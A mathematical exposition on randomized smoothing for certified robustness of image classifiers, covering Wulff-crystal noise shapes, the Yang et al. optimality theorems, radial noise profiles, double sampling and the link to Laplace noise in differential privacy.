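The average of F alone would not be enough, because the adversary chooses the direction. Against an L1 adversary in the plane, for example, noise on a rectangle 2 wide and ½ high has F = ½ for horizontal moves and F = 2 for vertical ones. The average is 1.25, but the adversary can move vertically and get 2. For the unit square, which is the crystal, F = 1 at all four vertices of the L1 ball. Breaking the square into two separate squares of area ½ raises F to 1.41, because each piece has its own front edge.

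The argument also shows that, for S of volume 1, the smallest possible Φ is d·Vol(W)^(1/d), where W is the crystal at its original size. Against an L1 adversary, this minimum is 1 in every dimension. Against an L-infinity adversary in three dimensions, W has volume ¼, so the minimum is 1.89, compared with 2.09 for the round ball and 2.48 for the octahedron. No other shape reaches the minimum, because a set with the same Φ would also have the least surface energy, and by the uniqueness clause of the isoperimetric theorem it must be a shifted copy of the crystal.

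The surface integral in step 1 takes some care when S is irregular. Yang and colleagues bound the exposed volume from above by the volume that the forward-facing surface sweeps out. For the matching lower bound, they integrate smooth functions with values between −1 and 1 over S and its shifted copy, compare the results, and apply the divergence theorem. Geometers study the same quantity through the *covariogram*, which gives the volume of overlap between a set and its shifted copy for each shift. The exposed volume is the volume of S minus its covariogram. *Random Measurable Sets and Covariogram Realisability Problems* (2014) relates the covariogram's slope at zero in a given direction to the set's total variation in that direction, and adds these slopes along the coordinate axes to get an anisotropic perimeter. Dividing that perimeter by 2d gives the surface energy for the L1 ball.

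### The theorem for noise with a varying density

For noise without a sharp edge, we start from a density q₀ that is *regular*, meaning that it and its gradient are integrable. A regular density can have creases, as the Laplace density does. We then replace each superlevel set of q₀ with a centred copy of the crystal that has the same volume. Superlevel sets shrink as the height rises, so the copies nest and define a new density q*.

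By construction, q* is *level-equivalent* to q₀, meaning that their superlevel sets have the same volume at every height. Yang and colleagues proved that q* has the smallest Φ(1/2) among all regular densities that are level-equivalent to q₀ and *even* (q(x) = q(−x)). Φ(1/2) is the growth rate that matters when the correct class barely wins the vote. The symmetry condition on B is the same as before.

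Under the theorem, the best level sets are cubes for L1 and balls for L2, but the theorem does not rank two densities that both have cubic level sets. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) therefore overstates the result when it says that uniform noise is the best choice for L1 and Gaussian noise the best for L2.

### Φ(1/2) as the ease of detecting a shift

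The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one region. Suppose an observer sees one sample, drawn with equal probability from the original noise or the shifted noise, and guesses which it came from. The best possible observer is right with probability ½ plus half the total variation distance. For Gaussian noise and a shift of 0.1σ, the distance is about 0.04, so the observer is right 52% of the time.

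For a shift by rv, the region with the largest gain consists of all points where q(x − rv) exceeds q(x). For small r, these are the points where the density falls in the direction v, and the distance grows at the rate

T(v) = ∫ max(0, −⟨∇q(x), v⟩) dx.

Φ(1/2) differs from this only in requiring the region to have probability ½. For an even density, this requirement does not reduce the achievable growth rate. The points where q falls along v are the mirror image of the points where it rises, so the two sets have equal probability, at most ½ each. At any remaining points q is flat along v. Adding half of these, by probability, to the falling region brings its probability to ½ and leaves its growth rate unchanged to first order. Φ(1/2) is therefore the largest value of T(v) over v in B, which is the fastest rate at which the adversary can make the shifted noise distinguishable from the original.

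This also means that Φ is largest at 1/2 for any even density, since no region can gain probability faster than T allows. Yang and colleagues use total variation again to prove limits on what any smoothing method can certify.

### Slicing a density into level sets

The *coarea formula* expresses the integral of a density's slope in terms of the surfaces of its level sets. For a one-dimensional example, suppose a density q rises from 0 to 0.3, dips to 0.1, rises to 0.3 again and falls to 0. The integral of |q′| is the sum of these rises and falls, 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0.

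Cutting the same density horizontally gives the same total as before. At heights below 0.1, the superlevel set is a single interval with two ends. Between 0.1 and 0.3, it is two intervals with four ends in total. Multiplying the number of ends by the range of heights and adding gives 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.0.

Merging each pair of intervals into one interval of the same length, centred at zero, leaves only two endpoints at every height. The density then has a single peak of 0.3, and the total is 0.6. If the original density was even, Φ(1/2) is half the total in both cases, so it drops from 0.5 to 0.3. In one dimension the crystal is an interval, and the theorem reduces to this rearrangement.

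In higher dimensions, surfaces take the place of the ends. Let U_t be the superlevel set at height t. Where the gradient has length ‖∇q‖₂, the surfaces at heights t and t + dt are dt/‖∇q‖₂ apart, so a steep density has closely packed level sets. A surface patch of area dA therefore bounds a layer of volume dA·dt/‖∇q‖₂. Multiplying by ‖∇q‖₂ cancels the denominator, and for any suitable function h,

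∫ h(x)·‖∇q(x)‖₂ dx = ∫ (∫ h dA over the surface of U_t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

Flat regions, where the gradient is zero, add nothing to the left side. They also add nothing to the right side, because at almost every height the level surface meets them in a set of area zero.

### The proof for general densities

The proof combines the slicing with the argument for uniform noise.

1. Since q is even, Φ(1/2) is the maximum of T(v) over v in B. T is convex, so the maximum occurs at a vertex.
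2. The maximum is at least the average over the vertices. Moving the average inside the integral gives Φ(1/2) ≥ ∫ ‖∇q(x)‖ dx, where ‖·‖ is the norm that defines the crystal's surface energy.
3. The normal to a level surface points along −∇q, so ‖∇q‖ is ‖∇q‖₂ times the cost ‖n‖ of a surface with that normal. Putting h = ‖n‖ in the coarea formula turns the integral into the sum over all heights of the surface energy of U_t.
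4. By the isoperimetric theorem, each U_t has at least the energy of a crystal with its volume. Hence Φ(1/2) ≥ d·Vol(W)^(1/d) · ∫ Vol(U_t)^((d−1)/d) dt. The right side depends only on the volumes of the superlevel sets, so it is the same for all level-equivalent densities.
5. For q*, every superlevel set is a crystal, which makes step 4 an equality. The symmetries of B preserve every one of these crystals, so T has the same value at all the vertices, and step 2 is an equality as well.

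The averaging over vertices has to come before the slicing. If the uniform-noise theorem were applied to each slice separately, the worst vertex could differ between slices, but an adversary has to choose one direction for the whole density. The average is over the same vertices for every slice, so the bounds can be added.

The minimiser is also unique. A density with the same Φ(1/2) as q* must have a shifted crystal as its superlevel set at almost every height. An even density has superlevel sets symmetric about the origin, so these shifts are zero.

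Much of the argument is older than randomized smoothing. Pólya and Szegő proved that replacing a function's superlevel sets with centred balls of the same volume never increases the integral of its gradient's length raised to any power p ≥ 1. As *The anisotropic fractional isoperimetric problem with respect to unconditional unit balls* (2020) notes, this follows from the isoperimetric inequality and the coarea formula. Alvino and colleagues introduced *convex symmetrization* to extend the result to lengths that depend on direction. As *Symmetrization with respect to the anisotropic perimeter and applications* (2014) defines it, convex symmetrization replaces each set with a scaled Wulff shape of the same measure, as in the construction of q*. *The Polya-Szego principle in the fractional setting* (2025) describes a further extension, also involving Wulff shapes, to energies that compare a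 function's values at pairs of distant points. Yang and colleagues added the link between the gradient integral and Φ(1/2), and the symmetry argument that leads from the average attack to the worst one.

### Densities with jumps, and densities that are not even

Yang and colleagues extended the second theorem to cover uniform noise by allowing densities of *bounded variation*, which may jump as long as their total rise and fall is finite. A jump contributes its height times the area of the surface where it occurs, weighted by the direction that surface faces. The coarea formula still holds because every height between the density's values on the two sides of the jump has a level set that runs along that surface. For uniform noise on a set S of volume 1, the superlevel set is S at every height up to 1 and empty above that, so the slicing integral equals the surface energy of S.

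The extension also covers mixtures, such as noise that is uniform on a cube half the time and Gaussian the other half. Yang and colleagues describe it as containing both earlier theorems, but it still requires an even density, whereas the first theorem allows sets S with no symmetry.

The theorem is false without the evenness condition. For a one-dimensional counterexample, take a sawtooth density that jumps from 0 to a height h and then falls linearly to 0. It is level-equivalent to a symmetric triangle with the same peak and base, for which Φ(1/2) = h. For the sawtooth, the region where the density falls has probability 1, so a region of probability 1/2 can include only part of it. The best choice is the tail beyond the median, which gains probability at the rate h/√2. The sawtooth's Φ(1/2) is therefore about 29% lower than that of the triangle, which would be optimal if the theorem held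 without evenness.

This advantage holds only for p near ½. The sawtooth has Φ(p) = h·√(1 − p) for p below ½, while the triangle has h·√(2p), which is smaller once p drops below ⅓. The two densities tie in total variation, since a small shift is equally easy to detect in both. Steps 2 to 5 of the proof do not use evenness. Crystal level sets minimise the worst-case growth of total variation among all level-equivalent densities, and evenness only ensures that this growth rate equals Φ(½).

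### Which balls are symmetric enough

The symmetry condition holds for the L1 ball because exchanging coordinates and reversing their signs can take any vertex to any other. Sign reversals alone are enough for the L-infinity ball. The condition also holds for a regular hexagon or octagon in the plane and for a regular icosahedron in three dimensions.

Stretching a ball preserves the condition. If a linear map A turns B into AB, every symmetry g of B becomes the symmetry AgA⁻¹ of AB, and the crystal W becomes AW. For example, if an adversary in the plane can move 2 units horizontally or 1 unit vertically, or split the move between the two directions as in the L1 norm, the crystal is a rectangle twice as wide as it is high, the same shape as the toy crystal with strong horizontal bonds. The theorem therefore also covers an adversary who can change one colour channel more than another.

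Yang and colleagues state their formal theorems only for polytopes, and the L2 ball is not one. But the same five steps work with an average over the whole sphere, because rotations carry any point of the sphere to any other. *Moments of the maximal number of empty simplices of a random point set* (2016) restates the known result that the slopes of a set's covariogram, integrated over all directions, give its perimeter. The averaged exposure is therefore a constant (¼ in three dimensions) times the ordinary surface area, and the ball minimises it.

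For other values of p, the Lp ball fails the condition. When p is strictly between 1 and infinity, every boundary point counts as a vertex. If p is above 2, the boundary of the planar ball has zero curvature where it crosses the axes and positive curvature on the diagonals. An invertible linear map cannot turn one kind of point into the other, so no symmetry connects them. If p is between 1 and 2, the curvature is infinite on the axes and finite on the diagonals, so again no symmetry connects them. Yang and colleagues claim optimality in their abstract only for "nice" norms, and a claim for every Lp ball would be too strong.

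Weighting the vertices of B equally can give a crystal whose noise is less safe than noise on the dual of B. Suppose B is the octagon with vertices (±1, 0), (0, ±1) and (±0.9, ±0.9), which all lie on the boundary of the Lp ball with p ≈ 6.6. At area 1, the crystal from equal weights has F = 1.12 at the vertices on the axes and F = 1.37 at those on the diagonals. The adversary moves diagonally, so Φ = 1.37. The dual of the octagon, also at area 1, has F = 1.29 at all eight vertices, so its Φ is only 1.29.

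The lower bound survives, however. Steps 1 to 4 of the uniform-noise proof work for any B and any weighting of the attack directions in it, because a weighted average of F also cannot exceed its maximum. Each weighting defines a surface energy with its own crystal W, and for every set S of volume 1,

Φ ≥ d·Vol(W)^(1/d).

For the octagon, equal weights give a lower bound of 1.25, which no shape attains. Putting about 82% of the weight on the diagonal vertices raises the bound to 1.29. The Wulff crystal for that weighting is the dual octagon, which attains the bound and is therefore the best shape.

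In the plane, the best shape for uniform noise is always the dual of B, turned by 90°. For a convex S that is symmetric about the origin, F(v) is the length of v times the width of S measured at right angles to v. So F(v) ≤ c for all v in B exactly when S fits inside a certain multiple of the turned dual, and the largest S that fits is that multiple itself. An Lp ball looks the same after a quarter turn, so the best shape against a planar Lp adversary is the Lr ball with 1/p + 1/r = 1. This is the second of the two natural guesses, and it explains why the dual had the lowest rate in every row of the two-dimensional comparison.

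In three dimensions there is no equally simple answer, but a weighting can still show that a round ball is close to the best shape when p is above 2. Suppose all the weight is on the eight diagonal points of the Lp ball. These are the corners of a cube shrunk by a factor of 3^(1/p), so the lower bound on the rate is 1.89 divided by that factor. The adversary's longest move is also diagonal, and noise on a round ball has a rate of 2.09 divided by the same factor. The round ball is therefore within 11% of the best possible rate for every p above 2.

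A numerical search over candidate distributions can also find good noise for these norms. *UniCR* (2022) approximates certified radii for any noise density and any p > 0 and uses them to tune the noise, for example by varying the exponent β in a density proportional to exp(−|x/α|^β) for each coordinate. In one of its comparisons, Gaussian noise gave the largest radius at most values of the top class's probability, whatever the norm, although all the distributions except the Cauchy gave very similar radii. Unlike the weighted lower bound, such a search cannot show how much better some untried noise might be.

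### One noise for every input

Both theorems also assume that the smoothed classifier adds the same noise at every input. An attack then only moves the noise, and the proofs cover only the effect of that move. If the noise also changed with the input, an attack could alter its width or shape too, and F(v) would no longer describe everything the adversary can do. Almost all smoothing methods satisfy this assumption, according to Yang and colleagues, but *ANCER* (2021) maximises the volume of the certified region separately for each sample. The theorems still apply to elongated regions if every input uses the same stretch, since a stretched L1 or L2 ball has a stretched crystal.

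## What the theorem holds fixed and how the noise should be spread

The theorem for varying densities holds the volumes of the superlevel sets fixed and applies only to very small shifts of inputs whose vote is nearly tied. It also doesn't determine how the noise should be divided among level sets once they have the right shape.

### Fixed volume and fixed σ

Stretching the noise lowers Φ, so a fair comparison has to fix some measure of spread. Level-equivalence does this through volume. Two level-equivalent densities have the same peak height and entropy, but their noise levels σ can differ. Experiments usually match σ instead, so a gain at fixed volume may shrink or grow at fixed σ.

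Uniform noise against an L1 adversary illustrates the difference between fixing the volume and fixing the noise level σ. Yang and colleagues computed the limit of the growth rate, as the dimension grows, for three shapes of volume 1. The table adds each shape's noise level and its growth rate after rescaling to σ = 1.

| Noise uniform on a | Φ at volume 1 | σ at volume 1 | Φ at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
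| Cube | 1.00 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| Round ball | 1.65 | 0.242 | 0.399 |
| Cross-polytope | 2.72 | 0.260 | 0.707 |

The cube performs best at equal volume and at equal σ, but its advantage over the cross-polytope falls from a factor of 2.72 at equal volume to 2.45 at equal σ, and its advantage over the ball falls from 1.65 to 1.38. At equal volume the cube has the largest σ of the three, which explains part of its advantage there.

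For the L1 adversary, the cube is in fact the best choice at fixed σ among all even densities. Take a line parallel to the i-th axis, and suppose the density has total mass m along it and peaks at height M. Moving along the line, the density must fall by at least M in total. A mass m that never rises above height M has a second moment of at least m³/(12M²), which it attains by filling an interval evenly. Combining these two facts over all parallel lines with Hölder's inequality gives

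σᵢ · T(eᵢ) ≥ 1/√12,

where σᵢ is the root mean square size of the i-th coordinate and T(eᵢ) is the rate at which total variation distance grows along that axis. For an even density, Φ(1/2) is the largest T(eᵢ), so it is at least 0.289/σ. Uniform noise on a cube attains this.

The change of constraint is also harmless for the L2 adversary. A ball has the smallest σ of any body of its volume, so replacing superlevel sets with balls lowers both Φ(1/2) and σ. The L-infinity crystal does not minimize σ for its volume. In three dimensions this crystal is the rhombic dodecahedron, whose σ is about 1% larger than that of a ball of the same volume, but its growth rate is 10% lower, so it is still better than the ball.

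### Votes far from a tie

If ρ is slightly above 1/2, the certified radius is close to (ρ − 1/2)/Φ(1/2), so the noise with the smallest Φ(1/2) gives the largest radius. For larger ρ, the radius also depends on the values of Φ at smaller p, and Yang and colleagues write that their theorem gives no information about radii for ρ away from 1/2.

Some information does carry over. For an even density Φ is largest at 1/2, so

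R ≥ (ρ − 1/2)/Φ(1/2)

for every ρ above 1/2. Crystal level sets therefore maximise this lower bound among level-equivalent even densities. But another density may exceed its own lower bound by a wide margin, and then the ranking can reverse.

This happens with Gaussian noise against an L1 adversary. If we follow the theorem and replace the Gaussian's spherical superlevel sets with cubes of the same volume, the new noise certifies an L1 radius of about 4.13σ·(ρ − 1/2) in high dimensions, where σ is the noise level of the original Gaussian. This radius is larger than the Gaussian's at ρ = 0.9 (1.7σ compared with 1.3σ) but smaller at ρ = 0.99 (2.0σ compared with 2.3σ). The Gaussian does better at the higher ρ because its growth rate is low when the error region is small, whereas the cubical noise has nearly the same growth rate at every p that matters. Laplace noise also certifies a larger radius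 than uniform noise on a cube when the vote is high enough.

### Shifts of finite size

A growth rate describes only the start of a shift. Write V(v) for Vol((S + v) \ S), the volume that a set S exposes when it moves by v. Suppose S moves by v and then by w. Any point of S + v + w that lies outside S is either outside S + v, or inside S + v but outside S. The points of the first kind have total volume V(w), and those of the second kind have volume at most V(v). Therefore

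V(v + w) ≤ V(v) + V(w).

Splitting a shift of rv into n equal steps gives V(rv) ≤ n·V(rv/n). As n grows, the right side tends to r times the initial rate of exposure, so a finite shift exposes at most that much volume.

A cube moving along an axis exposes exactly that much until it has moved by its full width, because every line through it parallel to that axis has the same length. A ball or a cross-polytope exposes volume more slowly as it moves farther, which helps the defender. In high dimensions, with σ = 1, an axis shift of r exposes 2N(r/2) − 1 of a ball's volume, where N is again the Gaussian distribution function, and 1 − exp(−r/√2) of a cross-polytope's.

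With uniform noise, even a perfect vote (ρ = 1) certifies shifts only up to the point where half the shape's volume lies outside its original position. Against an L1 adversary, this limit is 1.73 for the cube, 1.35 for the ball and 0.98 for the cross-polytope. The cube still certifies the largest shift, but its advantage is smaller than for tiny shifts. Its ratio to the cross-polytope falls from 2.45 to 1.77, and its ratio to the ball falls from 1.38 to 1.28.

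### How far from the centre the noise should lie

Once the level sets are crystals, we still have to choose the radial profile, which is how much noise lies at each distance from the centre. Level-equivalence cannot determine the profile, because two different densities with centred crystal level sets are never level-equivalent. Yang and colleagues fix the average size of the noise instead.

Let ‖x‖_W be the norm whose unit ball is the crystal W, so that ‖x‖_W is the factor by which W must grow or shrink for its surface to pass through x. For noise with density proportional to exp(−ψ(‖x‖_W)) in at least two dimensions, they prove that for every k > 0,

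Φ(1/2) ≥ (d − 1)·C / (E‖δ‖_W^k)^(1/k).

Here δ is the noise and C is a constant that depends only on the crystal and the adversary's ball. Within this family, fixing the average of ‖δ‖_W^k is equivalent to fixing the average of the kth power of any Lp norm of δ. When k = 2, this is also equivalent to fixing σ.

The proof writes r for ‖δ‖_W and starts from the identity Φ(1/2) = C·E|ψ′(r)|. Two inequalities then give the result.

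1. E|ψ′(r)| is at least Eψ′(r), and integration by parts shows that Eψ′(r) = (d − 1)·E[1/r]. The two sides are equal if the density never rises on the way out from the centre.
2. By Hölder's inequality, E[1/r] is at least 1/(E[r^k])^(1/k). The two sides are equal only if r always takes the same value.

No regular density can satisfy both conditions for equality. If r took a single value, all the noise would lie on one crystal surface and none inside it, so the density would have to increase somewhere between the center and that surface.

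In high dimensions, a density can fall all the way from the centre and still put almost all its probability near one level set. The volume at distance r grows like r^(d−1), which makes small distances unlikely, while the falling density makes very large distances unlikely. For Gaussian noise with d = 3,072, Yang and colleagues compute E[r]·E[1/r] = 1.00016, so the bound is nearly exact with k = 1. With k = 2, which corresponds to fixing σ, the factor is 1.00024.

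Any density that decreases outwards and has crystals as its level sets is a mixture of uniform noises on crystals of different sizes R. Its Φ(1/2) is proportional to the average of 1/R, and its σ is proportional to the root mean square of R. By Jensen's inequality, Φ(1/2) is smallest at fixed σ when every R is the same, so the best profile is uniform noise on one crystal. Against an L2 adversary in 3,072 dimensions, this noise lowers Φ(1/2) by only 0.024% compared with the Gaussian.

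### Computed radii in 3,072 dimensions

Yang and colleagues compared certified radii for many profiles at the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, with σ = 1. They held ρ fixed, which isolates the certificate from any effect of the noise on the base classifier.

One of their noise families has cubical level sets and a singularity at the origin. Its density is proportional to ‖x‖∞^(−j)·exp(−‖x‖∞/λ), where ‖x‖∞ is the L-infinity norm. Raising j concentrates the noise near the centre, and λ is then reset to keep σ at 1. The L1 radii are calculated from their formulas. The second column gives the standard deviation of ‖δ‖∞ divided by its mean.

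| Exponent j | Relative spread of the norm | L1 radius ÷ (ρ − 1/2) | L1 radius at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 3.46 | 1.38 |
| 2,972 | 10% | 3.41 | 1.36 |
| 3,070 | 71% | 1.41 | 0.57 |

Even at an exponent of 2,972, the factor r^3071 from the growth of volume dominates, so the norm still varies by only a tenth of its mean and the certified radius drops by 1.5%. At 3,070, the two powers almost cancel, the noise no longer concentrates near one cube, and the certified radius drops by nearly 60%.

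Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for other level sets. Densities concentrated on the same level set certified similar radii, and densities that did not concentrate did worse. For example, a Pareto distribution with a large power, drawn independently for each coordinate, certified the same L1 radii as Laplace noise, because both concentrate near the surface of a cross-polytope.

The tails of the noise affect the certified radius when ρ is high. Gaussian noise, noise with density proportional to exp(−‖x‖₂/λ) and uniform noise on a ball all concentrate near the same sphere. At ρ = 0.6, each certifies an L2 radius of 0.25σ. At ρ = 0.99, the first two certify 2.33σ, but the uniform noise, which has no tail outside the ball, certifies only 1.32σ. Yang and colleagues conclude that fatter tails increase the radius at high ρ, as long as the noise stays concentrated on its level set.

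Fatter tails hardly help noise with cubical level sets. As ρ approaches 1, the certified radius for exp(−‖x‖∞/λ) noise tends to infinity, whereas uniform noise on a cube never certifies a radius above √3·σ. But the growth rate of the exponential noise starts to fall only when 1 − ρ is below 1/(2d), or about 0.00016. At ρ = 0.99993, the highest value that 100,000 samples can establish, the tail adds about 0.0005σ to the radius.

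### The case for noise nearer the centre

A certificate computed at fixed ρ does not account for the possibility that a different profile would make the base classifier more accurate and so raise ρ. Zhang, Ye and colleagues make this argument in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020), which Yang and colleagues cite under an earlier title, *Filling the Soap Bubbles*. The soap bubble is the thin shell, about σ√d from the image, where nearly all Gaussian noise lies. Almost no noisy copy is close to the original, where one would expect the base classifier to be most accurate.

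Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the vote after the worst shift. It has the form

max over λ ≥ 0 of [λρ − D(λ)],

where D(λ) is the largest value, over all allowed shifts, of the integral of the positive part of λ times the original density minus the shifted one. They call λρ the accuracy term and −D(λ) the robustness term. For Gaussian and Laplace noise the bound reproduces the known certified radii. A good noise should lie close enough to the image to make ρ large, and should overlap enough with its shifted copies to keep D small.

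For L2, they multiply the Gaussian density by ‖x‖₂^(−k), and for L1 they modify Laplace noise in the same way. Raising k lowers the mean norm of the noise while barely changing the norm's variance. Lowering σ also lowers the mean norm, but it reduces the variance in proportion to σ². They illustrate this with d = 100 and argue that k therefore offers a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than σ.

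Zhang and colleagues found small but consistent gains in certified accuracy on networks that other researchers had trained with Gaussian or Laplace noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 43% to 46% at L2 radius 0.5 and from 23% to 25% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, it rose by one or two percentage points at every L2 radius they tested. For L1, the gains were between one and four points on both data sets.

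Yang and colleagues replied that they saw no evidence for the hypothesis. In their computed curves, a singularity at the origin only reduced the certified radius. Zhang and colleagues' argument also concerns ρ, so this result alone does not refute it, but two further experiments bear on ρ. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on centre-weighted noise and tuned its parameters, certified L2 accuracy only matched that of Gaussian noise. They also trained networks on one type of noise and tested them on another at σ = 0.5. Each network classified unperturbed images best under the noise it had been trained on, so noise nearer the centre was not easier for a Gaussian-trained network to handle.

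The two groups used different protocols, which may explain part of the disagreement. At fixed σ, multiplying the Gaussian density by ‖x‖₂^(−k) reduces the mean squared norm of the noise from dσ² to (d − k)σ². Unless d − k is small, the noise still concentrates in a thin shell, but with a smaller radius. Changing k therefore also allows finer tuning of the noise level for a network trained at one of a few fixed levels. If the noise level of the Gaussian baseline was not tuned as finely, some of the reported gain may come from a better noise level rather than a better profile.

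Zhang and colleagues regard the two papers as concurrent work on different questions, one about the shape of the level sets and the other about how concentrated the noise is towards the centre. On ImageNet at L1 radius 2.0, centre-weighting added one point to the certified accuracy of Laplace noise, while switching from Laplace noise to a uniform cube added 16 points in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

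### When the radial profile matters more

The profile has a larger effect when the certificate uses more than ρ. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measure the base classifier's accuracy under two noises. The first is used for the vote, as usual. The second is typically the same noise restricted to a ball of radius T, and it shows how often the classifier is right when the noise is small. The certificate then has to cover only error regions that fit both measurements. For a two-class problem, this one extra measurement could in principle give the true radius if the second noise were supported exactly on one class's decision region, but nobody knows how to find such a noise for a neural network.

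Their aim was a radius that grows with the dimension d. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) had proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a broad class of noises with independent coordinates, the largest certifiable Lp radius shrinks at least as fast as a constant times d^(1/p − 1/2) when p > 2. Among generalized Gaussian noises, the ordinary Gaussian is within a constant factor of the best in high dimensions, so choosing another noise from that family cannot remove this limit.

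Li and colleagues use a centre-weighted density proportional to ‖x‖₂^(−2k)·exp(−‖x‖₂²/2σ′²), with σ′ chosen to keep the noise level at σ. Suppose that the base classifier is right on essentially all Gaussian noise of length up to T, where T is some fixed percentile of that length. Then for d/2 − 15 ≤ k < d/2 and large enough d, double sampling certifies an L2 radius of at least

0.02·σ·√d.

This corresponds to an L-infinity radius of 0.02σ, whatever the dimension.

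The centre-weighting is essential to the proof. In high dimensions T is close to σ√d, and a shift v is nearly perpendicular to most noise vectors, so the squared length of the shifted noise is about ‖δ‖₂² + ‖v‖₂². The vote is safe if more than half the shifted noise stays inside the ball of radius T, where the classifier is known to be right. Gaussian noise allows only a small shift, because its length is almost always close to σ√d. The centre-weighted noise has the same mean squared length but a lower median. With Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setting, k = d/2 − 6, the median squared length is about 5.5% below the mean, so a shift of roughly 0.23σ√d leaves half the noise inside the ball. Li and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumption, no certification method for ordinary Gaussian smoothing can guarantee a radius of c√d for any positive c.

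The same profile slightly weakens an ordinary certificate. For k = d/2 − 6, the factor E[1/r]·√(E[r²]) is 1.07, so ordinary smoothing at ρ near 1/2 loses about 7% of its radius. Double sampling provides additional information in exchange for this loss.

The practical gain depends on the dimension and on sampling. The guaranteed 0.02σ√d is only 1.1σ for a CIFAR-10 image, a radius that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies at ρ = 0.87. For an ImageNet image it is 7.8σ, about twice the 3.8σ that ordinary smoothing can certify with 100,000 samples. But the theorem assumes that the classifier makes essentially no errors inside the ball, and a finite sample can't establish that. Li and colleagues simulated the case in which all N samples from the second noise are classified correctly, and used the resulting 99.9% confidence bound. Sampling error quickly suppressed the √d growth, although the radius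 stayed above that of ordinary smoothing and increased with N.

In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) varied a different part of the profile by replacing the square in the Gaussian exponent with a general power η. The density is then proportional to exp(−r^η/2s^η), where r is the L2 norm and s sets the width. At a fixed noise level and in high dimensions, the certified L2 radius hardly depends on η and converges to the Gaussian formula. They also found little dependence on η in experiments on real images, with both ordinary and double sampling.

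The thin shell explains the result for ordinary smoothing. The relative spread of the norm is about 1/√(ηd), which for d = 3,072 is 1.8% at η = 1 and 1.3% at η = 2. The analysis assumes that d is much larger than η. Uniform noise on a ball is the limit of infinite η, so the analysis does not cover it, which is why it can certify so much less than the Gaussian at ρ = 0.99.

With the centre-weighting factor r^(−2k), the exponent η does matter, because d − 2k replaces d in the formula for the spread. For d − 2k = 12, the relative spread is about 29% at η = 1 and 20% at η = 2. Shu and colleagues found that, under double sampling, a smaller η gives a larger guaranteed radius if the base classifier makes no errors inside the ball, but a larger η works better if it makes some, as real classifiers often do. Choosing η in this way raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4 percentage points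 over the original double sampling method.

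## The L1 ball: why uniform noise on a cube beats Laplace noise

Against an L1 adversary, the Wulff crystal is a cube, and the simplest noise with cubical level sets is uniform noise on a cube. Researchers first used Laplace noise, which they took from differential privacy, where noise has to meet a different standard. The level sets of Laplace noise are cross-polytopes, the same shape as the adversary's L1 ball.

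### Why Laplace noise came first

Differential privacy protects people whose records sit in a database. An analyst asks a question, and a randomized algorithm returns a noisy answer. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring databases (usually ones that differ in a single record) and any set A of possible answers,

P(A under one database) ≤ e^ε · P(A under the other) + δ.

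Under *pure* differential privacy (δ = 0), the probability density of each answer differs between the two databases by a factor of at most e^ε.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, noticed that an image fits this definition if one treats its pixels as the records. Two images are neighbours if they differ by a perturbation of at most a chosen size. Privacy then means that such a perturbation barely changes the distribution of the network's outputs, which is the property required for a certificate. The guarantee also holds after any computation on the noisy image, so nobody has to analyse the network's layers. They describe their system, PixelDP, as the first certified defence that both scaled to large ImageNet networks and worked with any type of model.

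For L1 perturbations, privacy research offered a ready-made tool. Laplace noise of width λ gives pure differential privacy with ε = r/λ against perturbations of L1 size r. The robustness test in PixelDP then requires the top class's average score to exceed e^(2ε) times the score of every other class. If the scores are votes and all the wrong classes count as one, this becomes ρ > e^(2ε)·(1 − ρ), which certifies an L1 radius of

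(λ/2)·log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

The 2 in the exponent comes from using the privacy bound twice, once to lower the correct class's vote and once to raise the wrong classes' vote. But the two votes add up to 1, so one use is enough. After a perturbation of size r, the wrong vote is at most e^(r/λ)·(1 − ρ). This stays below 1/2 as long as r is below

R = λ·log(1/(2(1 − ρ))).

Teng, Lee and Yuan derived this certificate in 2019, and it gives the largest radius that ρ alone can guarantee. That radius is about the same as the older formula's when the vote is nearly tied, but almost twice as large when the vote is lopsided. At ρ = 0.99, it is 3.91λ instead of 2.30λ. Zhang and colleagues recover the certificate as a special case of their lower bound. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares the two certificates for Laplace smoothing on CIFAR-10. At L1 radius 1.0, certified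 accuracy is 33.2% with the older certificate and 38.8% with the 2019 one, but at radius 2.0 the two are about level.

Laplace noise is a special case of the *K-norm mechanism*, which Hardt and Talwar (2009) introduced in *On the Geometry of Differential Privacy*. Suppose an analyst asks d linear questions about a database, and let K be the set of all changes in the true answers that can result from changing the database by at most 1 in L1 norm. The mechanism adds noise with density proportional to exp(−ε‖x‖_K), where ‖x‖_K is the norm whose unit ball is K, so the level sets of the density have the shape of K. To sample the noise, one draws r from a Gamma distribution with shape d + 1 and scale 1/ε, then draws a uniform point from rK. If the analyst asks for the database's entries themselves, K is the L1 ball and the noise is Laplace.

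This shape is a good choice for privacy. Hardt and Talwar proved that every purely private mechanism has a typical error of at least a constant times

d^(3/2) · Vol(K)^(1/d) / ε.

Their proof packs exponentially many well-separated points into an enlarged copy of K. Each point is the true answer for some database not too far from the empty one. If the errors were small, the noisy answer for each of these databases would land near its true answer with probability at least one half. Privacy would then require the noisy answer for the empty database to land near each point with at least a certain probability, and these probabilities would add up to more than 1. For the L1 ball, the bound grows like √d/ε. The error of Laplace noise grows at the same rate, so no other private noise can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

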